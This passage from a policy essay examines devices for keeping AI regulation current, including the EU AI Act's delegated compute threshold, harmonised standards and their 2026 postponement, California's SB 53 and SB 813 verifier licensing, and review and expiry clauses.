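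Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious problem was weak. Their earlier study of all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), had reached a similar conclusion.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had started measuring too late in the process. For 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, the agency spent an average of four years preparing each proposal and a year and a half turning it into a final rule. Pierce also argued that delay mainly affects the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes, so averaging them with thousands of routine rules hides it. Pierce went too far in using the EPA ratio to infer that most Interior Department rules took six to eight years, since a rule about a national park probably needs less preparation than a limit on toxic emissions. Pierce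 conceded that nobody had systematically studied the high-stakes rules.

Yackee and Yackee's figures support Pierce's main point, however. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60 percent of its rules on endangered species, which can involve complex science and political conflict. Rules on frontier AI would involve both, so the endangered species figure is the better guide. Delays also have causes besides procedure. Officials and experts told GAO that workplace safety standards were also delayed because the agency setting them changed its priorities and work on one standard took attention from others.

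### Letting a regulator change the number

A legislature can shorten the process by letting a regulator amend part of the law itself. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the Act's compute threshold as technology develops. The Commission writes the change, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' ministers block it within three months, a period they can extend to six.

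The Commission has had this power since August 2024, but the threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026. Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts also supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

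The Commission could have proposed a new number at any time, so procedure cannot explain this delay. The reason is more likely that a change in either direction has opponents. Raising the threshold would exempt models that some experts consider dangerous, and lowering it would cover more European companies. The article requires a change only when the Commission thinks one is necessary, and it sets no deadline for deciding.

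California considered a stronger version in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The draft would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by January 2027 and every year after that, changing the kind of measure as well as the number. The attorney general would have had to consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law covered them and whether outsiders could check. But if smaller developers or those well behind the frontier turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general would have had to ask the legislature to act.

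Legislators later removed this power, and the final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor in 2024, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 53 leaves updates to the definitions to the legislature, which can ignore the department's recommendations.

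If the attorney general's office had missed its annual deadline, the definition based on 10^26 FLOP would have stayed in force, so developers would never have been without a rule. This fallback would have allowed the same inaction as in Brussels, but the deadline would at least have made it visible.

### Leaving the details to a standards body

Legislators can also state a general requirement and leave the technical details to a standards body, where engineers from the affected companies do much of the work. In the European Union, the result is a harmonised standard. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it, regulators presume that any company following the standard complies with the law. A company can use another method but then has to show that it meets the requirement. The standards body can update the standard without going back to Parliament.

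The AI Act relies on such standards for high-risk systems. The Commission asked the European standards bodies in 2023 to finish them by April 2025, but they ran late. Companies therefore faced detailed duties from August 2, 2026 without an agreed way to meet them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, blames the late standards and slow national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. It moved the start of the duties to two later dates:

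- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.
- August 2, 2028 for AI that forms a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The amendment shows how fast the ordinary procedure can be when a deadline is close. The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on November 19, 2025. Negotiators agreed on May 7, 2026, and ministers gave final approval on June 29, according to the law firm Shumaker's summary, *EU AI Act* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original duties would have applied.

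The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that standards were available, with the two later dates as a backstop. Parliament and the ministers kept only the dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they stop companies from delaying the law by slowing down the standards they help to write. But if the standards are late again, companies will face duties in 2027 without them.

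A less noticed part of the amendment could discourage companies from improving their systems. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, when all of them apply. A company that sells hiring software therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major improvements afterwards. Most AI software goes out of date so quickly that customers will probably demand updates anyway. Even so, the exemption comes closer to freezing a design than a compute threshold does, because it directly penalises changing the design.

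Standards can also go out of date if the law refers to a particular edition, as the American headlamp rule did. The industry's later revisions then have no legal force until the regulator updates the reference.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A legislature can instead set a date by which officials must review a rule or on which the rule expires. If nobody acts, the old rule stays in force under a review clause and ends under an expiry clause.

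In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found only a handful of American health, safety and environmental programmes designed both to revise their rules as knowledge improved and to take steps to produce that knowledge.

American limits on fine particles in the air show how scheduled reviews work. In 1977 Congress told EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. EPA first limited fine particles in 1997, and Congress paid for a large research programme to settle the disputed science. EPA tightened the limits in 2006, 2012 and 2024. It often missed the deadline, but campaigners and states could then sue, and courts set a new date. SB 53's yearly recommendations have less force, because nobody can sue the legislature for ignoring them.

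An expiry date puts more pressure on officials, but it can end a useful rule by accident. A 2015 law protected American companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. Few members of Congress opposed it, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a deadlock over government spending, and Congress restored it only temporarily in November.

Expiry works better when another rule remains in force. If NHTSA's temporary permission for rectangular headlamps had lapsed, carmakers could still have sold round ones. A temporary permission lets a regulator try a new technology without promising to keep it.

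### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues proposed that governments begin with broad duties for frontier AI and make them more specific over time. A principle might require a developer to keep its models safe and secure, while a rule might require it to test each model for dangerous capabilities with a named procedure. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but they leave companies less certain about what they must do and cost more to enforce.

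Their recommendation rests on three assumptions about frontier AI: its risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are still new, and developers are in the best position to improve those practices. If any of these stopped being true, the case for principles would weaken. The proposal is also conditional on regulators supervising developers closely and urgently hiring more experts. Without that supervision, each company can decide for itself what a broad principle requires.

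Europe has since followed roughly this path. The July 2025 code of practice turned the AI Act's broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks into specific commitments, including one to make clear who in the company is responsible for managing those risks. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turned part of that commitment into a detailed checklist.

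The code requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The October report interprets these terms from their wording, the surrounding law and their purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Its checklist is a set of recommendations, so a developer can arrange its risk management differently, and the Commission can replace the checklist without amending the act.

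The sequence worked reasonably well here, partly because other industries had decades of experience in assigning responsibility for risk. The checklist would have been much harder to write for a subject such as detecting deception in AI models, which has no older industry to copy. Detailed requirements have also come first where outside experience was available, which may not be where the danger is greatest.

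### Licensed private verifiers

A government can license private organisations to check companies by methods the organisations choose, instead of writing the details itself. California adopted a mild form of this in SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organisation".

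1. An organisation applies, showing that it has the expertise and independence to assess the risks of AI systems. It also lists the benchmarks, measurements and methods it proposes to use.
2. The agency decides whether to designate it, and can suspend or end the designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.
3. The organisation reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and funding.
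4. The agency regularly reviews its own criteria and revises them as technology and good practice change.

If a test no longer suited newer models, a verifier could therefore stop using it without anyone amending a law. Several verifiers could also try different methods, giving the state evidence about which ones work.

SB 813's weakness is demand for verifiers, since it does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. That is a fairly small reward for paying outsiders to look for faults. Utah took a similar approach when it licensed certification authorities for digital signatures, and they attracted few customers. California's verifiers have better prospects because insurers and large customers may want an independent opinion on an AI model, but the state is relying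 on that demand to appear.

Developers will also pay the verifiers. SB 813 prohibits fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but a developer could still choose a verifier known for leniency next time. New York City's hiring audits had a similar arrangement, and auditors mostly reported the minimum. To prevent this, the licensing agency would have to check verifiers' work as well as their applications.

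Earlier drafts gave the state more control. The version the Senate considered in January 2026 created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The California State Assembly described a draft in which the commission would have written both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced ones for safety. Legislators dropped the commission and left the work to an existing agency. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a companion bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, with independence requirements. The system has no track record yet, and the verifiers' first annual reports will not appear until 2029 if the agency takes all the time it has.

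### What flexibility costs

Flexible rules are costly for companies because they have to guess what the rules will be. The European postponement hurt companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026, because slower competitors got at least 16 more months. More companies may wait next time. Vague requirements also leave companies guessing, as makers of new medical devices found until the FDA published guidance.

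A duty to use state-of-the-art tests is also harder to enforce, because a regulator has to show that better tests existed and that the developer should have known about them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August, when it gained the power to demand access to frontier models. Even a very capable team of that size would struggle to question the methods of every large developer. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise.

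A precise rule does not guarantee enforcement, as New York City's hiring audits showed. But it makes failures easier for outsiders to find, because anyone can compare a published audit with the required calculation.

Revision can also weaken a rule. President Biden's AI order was the easiest of the major AI rules to undo, because President Trump could revoke it alone. The European amendment postponed the high-risk duties and softened the duty to train staff who use AI, but it also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, legislators could not have foreseen how easy such images would become to make.

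The slow American procedure gives some protection against repealing a rule without good reason. In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA repealed a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Pierce criticises that ruling for encouraging the detailed judicial review that slows rulemaking. But the same review stopped the administration from dropping the rule without a good explanation, and NHTSA later required airbags.

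Legislators could allow revision in only one direction. Under American law, for example, the Energy Department may not weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances once it is in force. Such a restriction would be a poor fit for a compute threshold, which may need to rise as training budgets grow and fall as training becomes more efficient.

### Which device suits which AI mandate

Delegated amendment suits a compute threshold best, because the number needs frequent adjustment and developers need to know its current value. The law should set a date for each decision and require the regulator to publish its reasons even when it changes nothing, which would address the delay in Brussels. The regulator also needs permission to change the measure itself, for example from computation to research spending, because a new number cannot correct a measure that no longer tracks risk. California's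 abandoned draft offered most of this. The legislature could keep a veto, as the European Parliament does, to reduce the risk of a regulator quietly exempting a favoured company.

Evaluations change too quickly for a government agency to keep up by revising its prescribed tests, even every year. A statute could instead require developers to follow the state of the art and have a technical body list acceptable tests, each of which would expire after perhaps six or twelve months unless the body renewed it. Expiry is safe here because developers would still have to meet the general duty after a test lapsed, though with less guidance. Developers could also get advance approval for planned changes to their tests, as the FDA allows for planned changes to medical software under change control plans. Licensed verifiers could help run the tests, provided the government sometimes repeated their work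 to check the results.

How easy a human-in-the-loop requirement is to revise should depend on its purpose. If the person is there to catch errors, the requirement should have a review date and a test that would end it, such as a lower error rate without the person across a wide range of conditions, including rare ones. The regulator would need to collect that evidence itself, as EPA's researchers did for fine particles, because companies would otherwise supply figures that favour removing the person. If the person is there to exercise public power, as in a decision to detain someone or refuse asylum, the requirement should be in the statute, so that only the legislature can remove it. A slow procedure is an advantage when an agency could save money by removing the official.
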